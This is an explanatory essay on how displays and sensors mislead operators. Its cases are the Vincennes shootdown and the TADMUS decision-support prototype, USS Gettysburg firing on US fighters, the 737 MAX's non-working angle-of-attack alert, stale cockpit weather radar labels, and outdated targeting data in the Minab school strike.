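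In a second experiment, Hutchins and colleagues tested six pairs of officers, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Trained Navy personnel played the rest of the team so that weak support would not distort the results. Each pair faced four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention and many more in the background. On average, the officers took only half the actions that the rules of engagement required. They made a mean of 14 errors that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment, with a range of 9 to 22.

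Many of these errors were failures to act, such as taking no defensive measures when an aircraft came within range to launch a missile. Among errors that involved losing track of the situation, 29% were incorrect warnings to aircraft and only 3% were incorrect engagements. The two incorrect engagements were both against Mirage fighters, and they counted as errors because the officers had skipped a step such as identifying or warning the aircraft first. The experiment did not reproduce the shooting down of an airliner, and its error categories do not include a reversed altitude trend. The closest example is a report that an aircraft had turned away when it was still approaching.

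Later research shows how people can keep a first assessment despite evidence against it. In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher summarise studies of Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years' experience in air defence at sea. They first decided what kind of aircraft they were probably looking at, then checked a set of cues for that kind. The six most important cues, in order, were origin, transponder mode, intelligence reports, altitude, proximity to an air route, and radar emissions.

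When a cue did not fit, participants often changed their threat rating, but the researchers found no evidence that participants changed their minds about what kind of aircraft it was. In about 36% of these cases, participants offered an explanation for the mismatch. For the Vincennes crew, the first three cues on the list would have been a military airfield, a Mode II code and an intelligence warning. The climb came fourth, and someone who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 could explain it away.

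### The prototype, module by module

TADMUS researchers built a prototype to sit beside the existing Aegis displays. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe it in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* as mainly a "status" display, which shows the information the system has about a situation, rather than a "command" display, which gives only the recommended action. In interviews about earlier designs, officers had said they wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire, so the prototype let them call it up for any contact.

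The screen had six modules. The top half was for quick decisions about a single contact. *Track summary* listed its bearing, range, course, speed and altitude with clear labels, as well as the system's assessment of whether it was a threat. *Track history* showed its past movements on a graph, along with the range of its likely weapons and of the ship's own. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that has descended from 14,000 to 10,000 feet in the past minute. The graph showed the descent directly, whereas an officer using the old display had to remember the earlier altitude and subtract.

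*Response manager* addressed the many failures to act. For each planned action, such as sending a warning or firing decoys, it showed a bar running from the earliest to the latest range at which the action would work. A pointer moved along the bars as the aircraft approached, and colours marked the actions the crew had completed. This helped officers remember what the rules of engagement required, but it also put prompts for action next to the evidence about the aircraft.

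Below these, *comparison to normal values* used coloured chips to show whether each of eight measurements fitted a typical threat, fitted a typical non-threat, or was unknown. Moving the cursor over a chip showed the detail behind it, such as which fighter carries a particular radar. *Track priority listing and alerts* listed all contacts that needed attention and the next action for each.

The remaining module, *basis for assessment*, listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept for each. Its design drew on research into jurors, who tend to organise evidence into a story and choose the verdict that fits it. Hutchins and colleagues expected the module to make officers less likely to seize on early data, help them notice what was missing, and reduce the number of friendly aircraft they fired on by mistake.

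With the facts from the investigation, it might have looked like this for Flight 655:

| | Attacking fighter | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | One Mode II reply with a code used by F-14s; take-off from an airfield with fighters; course towards the ship; no answer to warnings | Mode III code throughout; steady climb; position inside an air corridor |
| Evidence against | Steady climb; no second Mode II reply; no fighter radar detected | One Mode II reply; no answer to warnings; 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure; three or four miles off the corridor's centreline |
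| Assumptions | The pilot has switched off his radar and is using a civilian route as cover | The Mode II reply came from another aircraft; the flight left late; the pilot isn't listening to the warning channels |

The right-hand column looks convincing now because the outcome is known. At the time, the evidence in each column was coherent, and a list like this does not show how much weight each item deserves. It is more useful than the label "F-14" mainly because it shows how much of the case for a fighter depended on one transponder reply.

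### The tests

Before building the prototype, the programme showed early designs to experienced officers. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) describes seven windows, including SABER, a forerunner of the evidence list. He sorted the officers into "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users". One officer's preferred screen had no SABER window, and officers who don't want an evidence list are unlikely to consult it in an emergency.

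In the main experiment, reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), eight expert Navy teams used either their current system alone or the current system with the prototype added. With the prototype, teams exchanged significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more critical contacts early in the scenario and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

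These improvements are useful and fit the purpose of the track history, the alerts and the response manager. But teams had either the whole prototype or none of it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the evidence list. The three measures also don't include wrongful attacks on civilian aircraft. More defensive action would have helped the captain of Stark, but Rogers needed a reason to hold fire.

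Eight teams would also be too few to measure such a rare error. Suppose crews with the old display shot down an airliner in one run out of 20. If eight teams completed four runs each, the chance of seeing no such error would be 0.95³², or about 19%. The old display could therefore produce the same result as a perfect one.

Liebhaber and Feher returned to the evidence list several years later. They considered the prototype successful overall but wrote that researchers had done little to investigate its threat-assessment ideas. Experienced Navy users had asked for improvements to the list, and the algorithm that ranked threats was too simple. Liebhaber and Feher developed a new one based on how officers judged aircraft. It started with a typical threat rating for the suspected kind of aircraft and adjusted it for each cue. For example, a speed of 250 knots near a coast added 0.2, and 500 knots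 added 1.8.

The algorithm's ratings had a correlation of 0.708 (*p* = 0.022) with those of 17 experienced participants. If this was an ordinary two-sided test, those figures correspond to only about ten data points. The algorithm shared about half of the variation in the human ratings and stayed within the range of disagreement among the experts. But agreeing with experts does not make a rating accurate. An algorithm that imitates officers who give great weight to origin and transponder mode would probably also have rated Flight 655 as a serious threat. The comparison also tested only the ratings, not whether officers make fewer mistakes when they have the list. Later experiments on showing alternatives address that more directly.

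The officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted preferred to see the rating as "high", "medium" or "low", because a number would make a subjective judgement look precise. The researchers recommended showing the rating's history and a full list of cues beside it, so that a single summary would not replace the evidence.

### Would the prototype have prevented the attack?

The altitude graph is the best reason to think so. The coordinator and the anti-air warfare officer both had the correct altitude available, but they had to compare it with an earlier reading during a battle. A rising line would have been much harder to mistake for a descent. Rogers could also have used it to check a spoken report himself in a second or two.

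But the graph showed only one track at a time, so Rogers would have had to select the aircraft first. His attention was on the gunboats, and the graph could have shown him a gunboat's movements instead. The anti-air warfare officer did not look at the read-out in front of him and might have ignored a graph as well. If the crew had confused two track numbers, a graph of the wrong aircraft would have made the false report more convincing, unless somebody noticed that its range or course was wrong.

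The evidence list would have been slower to use. The crew had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the order to fire, too little time to weigh two columns of evidence, and the list's designers intended other modules for such quick decisions. The list could have helped in the preceding minutes, when the "F-14" label became established, but only if it showed that the Mode II code had appeared just once and might have come from Bandar Abbas. If the software had treated the code as a property of the aircraft, the chips would have marked it as fitting a threat, and the response manager would have prompted the crew to defend the ship.

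The two reviewers also disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have changed the decision. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and other signs of danger remained. Rogers said altitude was one of many pieces of information. He had already held off firing at 20 miles because the ship had detected no matching radar emissions, which suggests contrary evidence could sway him.

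A working altitude graph would therefore probably have made the false report less likely, and it might have given the airliner more time. The experiments do not support a stronger claim, because they reproduced the workload and uncertainty of a combat centre but not the danger.

Crowe also argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 identification, since the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". If he was right, removing the false Mode II code from the display would not have been enough. The crew also needed to know that a rule about where the flight began could produce the original label without any evidence of the aircraft's intent.

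## Sensors that fail or disagree: USS Gettysburg and the Boeing 737 MAX

The crew of the Vincennes gave too much weight to a single transponder reply. In December 2024, the crew of another US cruiser, the Gettysburg, made nearly the opposite mistake in the Red Sea. Their screens showed no friendly identification for two American fighters, and they mistook the fighters for missiles and fired at both. The ship's identification equipment had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch believed it was working.

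The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both began with a sensor that kept sending readings, but the readings were wrong. A second sensor on the same aircraft gave a different reading, but most 737 MAXs had no working alert to tell the pilots that the two disagreed.

### Silence, failure and contradiction

The electronic challenge to the fictional coastal contact used identification friend or foe (IFF), whose current encrypted military version is Mode 5. If a contact doesn't reply, that is some evidence that it isn't friendly, but only if the ship's own equipment is working.

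An invented example shows how much this matters. Two contacts approach a ship, and the crew think there is a 90% chance that both are friendly aircraft and a 10% chance that both are missiles. A friendly transponder fails to answer 10% of the time, and missiles never answer. If both contacts are silent and the ship's equipment works, the probability that they are friendly falls to

(0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 0.08

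If the ship's equipment has failed, silence is certain whether or not the aircraft are friendly, so the probability that they are friendly stays at 0.90. If the crew give failure a 25% chance, two friendly aircraft would both be silent with a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.2575, and the probability that they are friendly is about 0.70. The same two blanks are therefore consistent with a probability of 0.08 if the equipment works, 0.70 if the crew are unsure, or 0.90 if it has failed.

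Both blanks depend on the same equipment on the ship, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Two friendly transponders rarely fail together, so when two contacts the crew expected to be friendly are both silent, the crew should suspect their own equipment. In this example, the chance that it has failed rises from 25% to 75%.

Contradiction is different because both sources are reporting. Suppose two sensors measure the same angle, each with a standard deviation of one degree, and one reads 5 degrees while the other reads 26. The usual formula for combining two equally good measurements gives 15.5 degrees, which is far from both readings, with a standard deviation of 0.7. That standard deviation depends only on the sensors' assumed accuracy, so it stays at 0.7 however far apart the readings are. An operator who sees only the combined value sees a number that looks more precise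 than either reading and is probably wrong. Well-designed software checks whether the readings are compatible before combining them, but the operator also needs to know when they fail the check.

### Two missiles in about a minute

The main evidence about Gettysburg is a 152-page command investigation that the Navy released in December 2025 with heavy redactions. It gives times in UTC, which the military calls Zulu time, so the shots are dated late on 21 December in the report, though it was early on 22 December in the Red Sea.

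The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for a strike group led by the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December the group carried out its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The response came sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. According to Marine Corps Times, the cruiser's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to voice concern. Later that night, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

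They had not. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted investigation, lists the aircraft still in the air as two defensive patrols, the refuelling jets and an E-2D radar aircraft. His chronology continues:

- At 23:23 Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks.
- At 23:24 the ship announced by radio that it was engaging one of them, and fired an SM-2 missile in what the crew regarded as self-defence.
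- About 40 seconds later it fired a second SM-2 at the other track.

Marine Corps Times puts the launches slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26.

The first target was an F/A-18F Super Hornet at about 2,000 feet, which had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and rescuers later recovered them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another launch, and accelerated. The second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. AP reported that the ship stopped this missile, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the missile deactivated before impact, but neither version fits the aircrew's account well. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but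 did not fire.

At 23:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on a contact previously identified as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer supervising the battle for the admiral, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. At least one person in the group could therefore see evidence against the missile label at about the time of the shots, but it did not reach Gettysburg in a form that stopped the second shot.

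### Why the friendly jets looked unknown

Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators about several intermittent IFF faults. The list quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* includes stale IFF returns, missing Mode 5 returns, "spiral tracks" and a failure to correlate IFF with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships and aircraft share radar measurements.

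These faults would mislead an operator in different ways. A stale return is an old reply that stays on the screen, so an operator may think it has just arrived. A missing Mode 5 return makes a friendly aircraft look like one that didn't reply. When IFF fails to correlate with the shared network, the ship may have received a valid reply that the software hasn't attached to the track other ships and aircraft are following. The track then remains unidentified even though the system holds evidence that the contact is friendly.

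Shukla reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shooting. There were five failures and resets in the last five hours, and nobody reported them upward, although the strike group's standing orders required every US ship to have working IFF. Presumably someone performed or recorded those resets, so some of the crew knew about the problem. But the watch changed while the jets were returning, and according to The Washington Times, the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The two jets appeared to them as unknown contacts.

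Link 16, a radio data network on which each aircraft automatically broadcasts its position and identity, should have provided another identification. Marine Corps Times reports that it was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, so the longest outage that evening ended more than two hours before the shots. But the investigators also found "numerous losses" in the preceding days and hours, and they listed a problem with the self-reported positions among the ship's deficiencies. Business Insider reported that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system early in the deployment, affecting both tracking and identification.

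Radar was also less useful than usual. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The E-2D overhead was having radar trouble too. When coverage is restored, an aircraft can appear as a new contact close to the ship, without the track history that would have shown where it came from. The public parts of the investigation do not establish that this happened with the two jets.

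Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same general type, thinks it did happen to the first jet. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its findings, he claims that an operator received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter operation. When the radar detected the jet again, someone identified it as a missile. Eyer also says that another operator recognised the jet's radar emissions and pressed a button to report them, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. He does not name his sources, and the published findings don't confirm these details. If he is right, the people deciding whether to fire did not see two pieces of evidence against the missile label.

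Eyer adds that during an attack of this kind, ships must shoot down anything they have not positively identified as friendly. That rule makes some sense when missiles are arriving and IFF works. But when IFF fails, the rule can make every friendly aircraft a target, because ships rely on IFF for that identification.

The fault can also lie in the aircraft. Shukla compares Gettysburg with the Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado near its base in Kuwait in 2003, killing both crew members. US investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. Status indicators for the battery's own equipment would not have revealed such a fault, so operators have to allow for friendly aircraft that cannot answer an IFF query, even when their own equipment is working.

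### Training, backup and cohesion

The Navy's public explanation emphasizes human factors more than equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that crew members keep speaking up when they think a superior is about to make a mistake.

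Plenty of evidence supports this explanation. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. One strike group official told investigators he would have liked a joint exercise at sea longer than two days, because the ships never had a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the air-defence staff attending the briefing for the strikes. Shukla reports that the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and that these did not include the plan for the defensive aircraft.

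The investigators also found that the watchstanders had enough information and time to prevent the shooting and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They judged the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

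These findings weaken the idea that a better display would have been enough. One person noticed the blue tracks and another shouted over the radio, but nobody with authority ordered a halt for almost five minutes. A crew that doesn't challenge its captain about a suspicious track may also stay silent about a warning light.

But the investigators did count the faults in IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made the decision imprudent, and thought the captain had been able to understand and reduce these problems. On this reasoning, a known fault in the identification system was itself a reason to hold fire. The investigators also blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. A crew can train to question a silent contact, but new operators who arrive during a battle will usually assume that their equipment works unless someone tells them or the screen shows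 that it doesn't.

The Navy has since acted on both explanations. Officials told reporters it had started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. One officer said the IFF interoperability problem had affected ships "across the board". Better training on one cruiser would not have fixed that software. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell which status indicators the watchstanders had, so it remains uncertain how much the display was to blame.

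### Two vanes on the nose of an airliner

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose. The left vane sends data to the captain's instruments, and the right vane sends data to the first officer's.

The aircraft also had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack seemed too high in certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one vane on each flight. If that vane read too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally.

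Boeing had designed an alert that would show the words "AOA DISAGREE" on the pilots' main displays when the vanes' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was meant to be standard on every 737 MAX. In May 2019, Boeing said the display software had mistakenly linked the alert to an optional indicator of the angle itself. The alert worked only if the airline had bought that indicator. A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

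Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company reviewed the missing alert and decided that it did not affect safety and that the fix could wait for the next planned update of the display software. Boeing did not tell airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, until after the first crash. Pilots who saw no alert could therefore reasonably infer that the vanes agreed, but their software would not have displayed the alert even if the vanes had disagreed.

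### The flight before the crash

The best evidence about the consequences of the missing alert is in the final report on the first crash, which Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) published in October 2019. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair company had calibrated the replacement wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high.

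On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake during takeoff, which normally warns of an approaching stall. Alerts also appeared for disagreements between the airspeed readings and between the altitude readings. The 737 uses angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude readings, so the bad vane had distorted both. The captain compared the two main displays with the standby instrument, concluded that his own side was wrong, and handed control to the first officer. When the nose kept dropping, the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, flew on to Jakarta by hand, and landed safely.

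In the maintenance log, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light from another system, but not the shaking column or the switches he had used. An engineer cleaned out parts of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, and returned the aircraft to service with the faulty vane still on it.

The next morning, 29 October, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610. The column shook again, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

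KNKT listed the missing alert among nine factors that contributed to the crash, mainly because its absence made the fault harder for maintenance to diagnose. A difference of 21 degrees was more than enough to trigger the alert, but it did not appear on the flight to Jakarta, so the crew could not write it down. Without the alert to help him find the faulty vane, the engineer had only the symptoms, which pointed him to the air-pressure system.

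### Was the alert necessary?

Boeing said in 2019 that pilots needed neither the alert nor the optional indicator to operate the aircraft safely, and that both provided only supplemental information. In its view, airspeed, altitude, attitude and the shaking column gave pilots everything they needed, and it based its checklists and training on these.

The flight to Jakarta supports this to some extent. Its crew had no alert and still landed safely, after using the standby instrument to work out which side was wrong. The alert would not have told them which vane was faulty, and its checklist contained no action, only a note that errors in airspeed and altitude might follow. On Flight 610 it would have added another message to a cockpit that already had several. The FAA also told the House committee that its safety regulations did not require the alert, although Boeing had to deliver it in working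 order once it was part of the approved design.

But Boeing's argument concerns what pilots need to read to fly, and on this aircraft the MCAS software could also move the tail based on a single vane's reading. A fault in that vane was therefore not supplemental information, even if no pilot ever looked at the angle of attack.

The argument also depends on pilots quickly recognising the problem from its effects. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in September 2019. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions to unintended MCAS commands in a simulator, it reproduced the nose-down movement but not the failed vane that could cause it, so the pilots did not also face a shaking column and conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. The NTSB recommended better diagnostic tools to help pilots see which failure is causing several alerts and what to do first.

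KNKT's point about maintenance is even harder for Boeing to answer, because a flight can end safely and leave a dangerous fault for the next crew. The captain had logged both disagreement messages he saw, so he would probably have logged a third. That entry might not have saved Flight 610, since the engineer could have misunderstood it or replaced the wrong part, but it would have given him a direct reason to check the vanes.

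Boeing was probably right that a skilled crew could fly the aircraft without the alert, but wrong to conclude that its absence did not affect safety. A working alert would not have made the original MCAS safe, either. When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required a working alert on every aircraft and new software that compares the readings from the two vanes and keeps MCAS from acting when they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The software helps pilots more than the alert does, because it removes the danger without requiring them to diagnose it.

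### What a disagreement display should show

"AOA DISAGREE" names the quantity in dispute and stops there. A more useful display would show which source dissents, whether each source is healthy, and what follows if the dissenting source is right. With the facts that investigators later established, it might have looked like this:

| | Gettysburg | Lion Air |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | The cruiser's track is labelled a missile; a display elsewhere in the strike group has it as friendly | The left vane reads 21 degrees higher than the right |
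| Health | Mode 5 has failed and restarted five times in five hours | Mechanics have just replaced the left vane; the captain's instruments disagree with the standby |
| If the dissenting source is right | The target is a US jet on its way to land | The aircraft is close to a stall |
| If it is wrong | A missile is approaching the ships | The software is pushing the nose down for no reason |

The health row is the hardest to fill in. A disagreement between two vanes doesn't show which one is faulty, so the display needs something else to compare them with. In the second MAX crash, in Ethiopia, the left vane jumped to almost 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one read about 15. An airliner that has just left the runway can't be flying at 75 degrees to the air, so a simple plausibility check would have identified the faulty side. The Lion Air vane was wrong by 21 degrees, which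 is less obviously implausible, and in that case the standby instrument was the better guide. In December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing to fit the MAX with software that also estimates the angle from other measurements.

An additional source helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the others. Eyer claims that faults in one software system on Gettysburg held up IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and messages about radar emissions. If so, an operator who checked all three would have found that they agreed only because they were all blank. Two AI advisers that learned from the same data can also share a mistake. A display should therefore show when several sources pass through one piece of equipment, since this affects both their provenance and their health.

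The last two rows of the table matter because the crew may have to act before anyone settles the disagreement. On the Lion Air aircraft, the two possibilities called for opposite movements of the controls, and the pilots could not have worked out the second possibility from any display because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. On Gettysburg, waiting was safe if the contact was a jet but could have been fatal if it was a missile. Showing the captain both consequences leaves the choice to him, but gives him a reason to use his remaining seconds to radio the carrier.

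How to show source status is a separate problem. With eleven Mode 5 failures a day, an alarm would sound about every two hours, and the crew would learn to reset the equipment and carry on, much as Gettysburg's apparently did. An alarm also stops once someone acknowledges it, so the next watch never hears it. A mark that stays beside every affected track would still be visible to them. The two jets' tracks could have carried a label such as "IFF unreliable: no reply is not evidence" instead of a blank.

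But such a label could have made a crew that took it seriously slower to fire at real missiles. IFF failed so often that the label might have been on the screen for much of the week, including the hours when missiles were arriving. The label would also need a self-test that can detect the fault, which is difficult when failures are intermittent, because a system can pass its test at 23:20 and drop a reply at 23:23. Regularly challenging an aircraft the crew already know to be friendly, such as the E-2D overhead, would test the whole path from the antenna to the screen. If the E-2D also showed up as unknown, the crew would have good reason to doubt the equipment before they doubted the jets.

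## Old data that looks current: cockpit weather radar and the Minab school strike

One of the faults on Gettysburg made old identification replies look new. Old data can also look new when all the equipment works. Each item on a display has several times associated with it: when a sensor made the observation, when somebody created the file, when the file arrived, and when the software last redrew the screen. Software can show any of these as the data's age, and the last three are always more recent than the first.

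Weather displays in two small American aircraft labelled storm images as one minute old when the radar data were at least five minutes old, and both aircraft crashed. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US officials have told reporters that the missiles were American and that a military database still listed the school as part of a naval base. CNN's sources say that commanders bypassed warnings about the age of such records.

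### How a radar image reaches the cockpit

NEXRAD (Next Generation Weather Radar) is the US network of ground weather radars. Each antenna takes several minutes to turn through full circles at several angles above the horizon, and the site then sends out its data. A weather service combines data from many sites into one picture, called a mosaic. Aircraft receive it from private satellite services or from FIS-B (flight information service-broadcast). The pilot sees rain as coloured patches on a map, with a label such as "1 min".

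AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that this label gives the age of the mosaic, not of the weather. The label leaves out the time that radar sites take to detect the weather and deliver their data, and the wait until the service makes its next mosaic. According to Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous*, a new mosaic also may not contain new data from every site, so a service that issues a picture every five minutes can still show much older weather.

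An invented example shows how far apart the times can be. A pilot looks at the display at 14:12:

| Event | Time | Age at 14:12 |
|---|---|---:|
| Radar A observes a storm near the destination | 13:59 | 13 min |
| Radar B observes a storm along the route | 14:04 | 8 min |
| The weather service makes the mosaic | 14:11 | 1 min |
| The display redraws the map | 14:12 | 0 min |

Each of these ages is correct, but for a different thing. The mosaic's age is easy to show because the mosaic is one file with one creation time, but the data from each radar site has its own age. A single label would have to show 13 minutes to avoid understating any of these ages, and that is too old for the storm along the route. Ideally, the display would show the age of whichever storm the pilot selects. To make that possible, the weather service must send the observation times with the picture, because cockpit equipment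 can't recover them later.

Many of these maps also show the aircraft's position, which satellite navigation updates continuously. The aircraft symbol moves smoothly among storm images that are minutes old, so the whole map can look live.

### The 2012 safety alert

The NTSB (2012) issued a safety alert about these labels in June 2012, after investigating two fatal accidents. In the first, on 25 March 2010, a Eurocopter AS350 helicopter hit the ground near Brownsville, Tennessee. Its display had received a single mosaic, roughly halfway through the flight. The mosaic was labeled as about one minute old, but the weather in it was about five minutes old.

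The second aircraft was a Piper Cherokee Six, a light aeroplane whose weather data were at least six minutes old, according to CNN's *NTSB* (2012). ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar* gives a range of five to eight minutes across the two accidents, and also reports that the displays labelled the data as one minute old.

Cockpit weather radar data can be as much as 20 minutes older than its label indicates, according to HeliHub's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert on Limitations of In-Cockpit Weather Radar Displays* (2012). In the worst case, a label of "5 min" could appear on a radar image showing weather from 25 minutes ago.

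CNN also reported that some companies advertised their images as "real time", and that the NTSB thought the pilots may have misread the time stamp. Nobody can know whether either pilot would have turned back with a correct label. In the helicopter, the hidden part of the delay was only about four minutes. The pilot never received a second image, which may have done as much harm, because the storm kept moving for the rest of the flight.

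The NTSB's December 2015 revision of the alert notes that the maximum difference varies between FIS-B and satellite services, and from one provider to another. Pilots therefore can't correct the label by adding a fixed number of minutes.

### A storm that keeps moving

Suppose a pilot is 12 minutes from landing. The display shows the edge of a storm 10 nautical miles west of the airfield, with a label of "1 min". The storm is moving east at 36 knots, or 0.6 miles per minute. The pilot's chances depend on how old the image really is:

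| True age of the image | Edge of the storm now | Storm reaches the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.4 miles to the west | 3.7 minutes after the landing |
| 8 minutes | 5.2 miles to the west | 3.3 minutes before the landing |
| 21 minutes | 2.6 miles past the airfield | 4.3 minutes ago |

A pilot who trusts the label will expect to land almost four minutes before the storm arrives. But the storm will reach the runway before the plane if the delay is as long as the longest one in the two accidents. In the NTSB's worst case, the storm is already over the runway while the map still shows clear air there.

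Software could move the storm forward by the right distance, much as a tracker moves a contact that the radar has missed. But storms also grow, weaken and change direction, and new ones can form between two images. The corrected picture would be a forecast, and it would also need a label telling pilots so.

Plane & Pilot recommends using the mosaic for long-range planning, not for picking a way between storms. In the example, the storm moves 4.8 miles during the eight-minute delay. That makes little difference to a detour 50 miles away, but it could nearly close a five-mile gap.

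### Did pilots already know?

Air Facts Journal, a magazine for pilots, said the NTSB's alert told pilots what they already knew. It called the alert an insult to the people who had been teaching pilots for years that the label gave the age of the picture, not of the weather. But the NTSB's complaint was specifically that it had found no guidance on how large the difference could be. A pilot who knows there is some delay could still assume it is a minute or two and be wrong by a quarter of an hour.

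Some research suggests, though, that pilots do not always realise how old the images are, and that their decisions can suffer as a result. The label's format may be part of the problem. Pilots can read an age such as "8 min" directly, but they have to subtract a clock time from the present time, and if it is in UTC they may also have to convert it. A better format won't help if the label is based on the wrong event.

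According to a later article in Aviation Week, current pilots probably all know about the delay, because pilot handbooks now cover it. Yet the article lists 13 accidents from the NTSB's database in which NEXRAD featured in the analysis, eight of them involving loss of control in flight. This count is hard to interpret without the number of flights on which the same images kept pilots away from storms, which is probably far larger. But it suggests that a general warning in a handbook is not enough. The pilot has to remember the warning at the right moment and guess a correction, while the display shows a precise and reassuring number.

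### From naval base to school

The Minab strike is harder to reconstruct, because most of what is public about the targeting comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have an interest in who gets the blame. The Pentagon began an investigation in March 2026. According to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, US Central Command received the investigation's findings in April and did not share them.

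In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. On 24 November, Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) still described the case as unresolved and, citing legal scholars, said the United States had not acknowledged the strike.

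The site's history is clearer because reporters and human rights groups could check it on satellite images. In 2013 the building stood inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the Iranian force whose navy was one of the main US targets. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were also removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was marked out, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

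*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that gives the same dates for the wall. The naval installation remained less than 100 yards away, which would explain why planners were interested in the block but not why they aimed at the school.

The US record did not reflect these changes. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had sent Central Command data with a code that marked the building as military. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. They were supposed to check older data against recent imagery, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had.

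### The note in the wrong system

An analyst detected changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. People who later opened the target's record would have seen no sign that the note existed. The report is the fullest account and is based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

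The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reporting that the main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

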